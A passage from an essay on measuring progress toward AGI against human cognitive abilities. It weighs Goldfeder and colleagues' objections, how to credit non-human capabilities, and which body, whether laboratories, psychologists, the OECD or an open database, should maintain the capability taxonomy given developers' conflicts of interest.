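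Goldfeder and colleagues reply that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. I think they are right, since knowing what would be possible with infinite memory doesn't help someone who wants to know what a system can do now. But their objection doesn't apply to a measure restricted to the human range, because such a measure doesn't require that people can learn everything.

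Their feasibility objection is weaker. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which, in their summary, means that no single learning method works best for every problem. That counts against a system meant to be the best at everything. Matching an educated adult across the range of human cognitive abilities is a much more modest aim, and educated adults show that one finite system can achieve this.

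They also object to the name, since a definition limited to people can't be fully general. This is fair, but the measurement would be just as informative under another name. They answer that a field's goal affects what it builds, and that copying people is too narrow an ambition. That may be true, but a researcher can measure AI's progress relative to people without wanting AI to stop at human abilities.

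Their alternative still needs some kind of list. A system has to exceed people at "any task humans can do", so testers would need to sample human tasks, and a taxonomy is a reasonable way to do that. Outside the human range, the definition counts only tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. Someone would therefore have to decide which non-human tasks matter, which is the same problem an admission rule has to solve. They also conclude that their goal favours systems that learn internal models of the world, an approach LeCun has promoted for years.

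On balance, non-human capabilities shouldn't earn points toward AGI themselves, but they can help a system earn points for human abilities. Suppose a robot finds its way around a house with laser scans instead of cameras. It should get full credit for navigation, because DeepMind's taxonomy applies regardless of how a system does a task. It should get no extra credit for the lasers, and it would still fail a test that required it to read a poster. A separate profile can record what the laser scanner adds, for users and regulators who care about more than the human comparison.

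### Who should maintain the list

A laboratory knows its own systems best and may see a new capability months before anyone else, but it also has an interest in how the taxonomy treats that capability. Google sells one of the DeepMind paper's two examples, image generation, and its parent company owns Waymo, whose cars use the other, LiDAR. There is no sign that this influenced the choice of examples, and Burnell and colleagues left both capabilities out of the taxonomy. Still, the company would benefit if a later version featured them prominently.

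The closer a system gets to the threshold, the more its developer gains from keeping weaknesses out of the taxonomy compared with adding strengths. If a system scores 95 percent across ten equally weighted domains, adding a domain that it passes completely would raise its score by less than half a point, while adding one that it fails completely would lower it by almost nine points.

Some companies may prefer not to reach the threshold. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) call the companies' definitions of AGI political instruments, because they direct attention to certain capabilities and help justify existing business models. They describe how a declaration of AGI became a term in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, with a threshold of $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents. Such a term can give a company reason to delay the declaration or keep the definition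 vague, depending on who benefits from it. Definitions of AGI can also become evidence in court, as in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that GPT-4 had already achieved a form of AGI.

Burnell and colleagues want independent audits of tasks and results. These audits should also cover the taxonomy, since a developer who can't alter the answers could still influence which questions count. Academic psychologists could do this, and they have maintained CHC theory for decades. But they work slowly compared with AI developers. The emotional intelligence study was replicated after five years, while GPT-5 came out two years after GPT-4.

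The OECD is another candidate. It already publishes capability indicators that it expects to revise, and it has published psychologist Patrick Kyllonen's review of human ability taxonomies. It doesn't sell AI models, although its member governments have their own industries to promote. An open database like the Cognitive Atlas could be updated faster and record disagreements, but someone would still have to decide which version is official.

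These roles can be divided. Anyone could propose an entry in an open database, including a laboratory that has found something odd in its own system. A body that builds no models could decide whether to accept each entry, under rules it had published in advance. A laboratory that argued for or against an entry would have to disclose how its systems perform on it. Provisional entries could appear within weeks without affecting any score, but changes to the human core would have to wait for evidence from people.
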